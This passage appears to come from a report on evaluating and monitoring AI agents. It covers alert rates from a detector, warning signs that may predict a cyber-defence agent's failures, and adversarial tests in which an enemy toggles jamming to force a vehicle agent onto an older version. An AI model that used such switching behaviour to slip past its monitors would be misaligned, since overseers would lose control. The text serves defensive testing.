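- An expiry date, even if nothing seems to have changed.

The number of alerts is easy to monitor because nobody has to know which computers are clean. If 10% of computers are compromised, 400 checks should produce about 68 alerts with the original detector and about 176 after the software update that raised the false-alarm rate to 40%. An increase could mean more attacks or a higher false-alarm rate, and either is a reason to retest.

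Warning signs can help distinguish failures from normal operation. In driving records that included 1,402 crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.88, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a European Commission presentation. Nobody has shown that requests for help or blocked actions predict a cyber-defence agent's failures as well, so the evaluator should use the records from staged release to check whether they do.

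Until the designers fix the retrained B, the vehicle can keep the old version. They might instead install both versions and have the vehicle switch to the old one whenever the radio link drops. That combination is a new agent, and its tests should include an enemy who turns jamming on and off to force it to switch.
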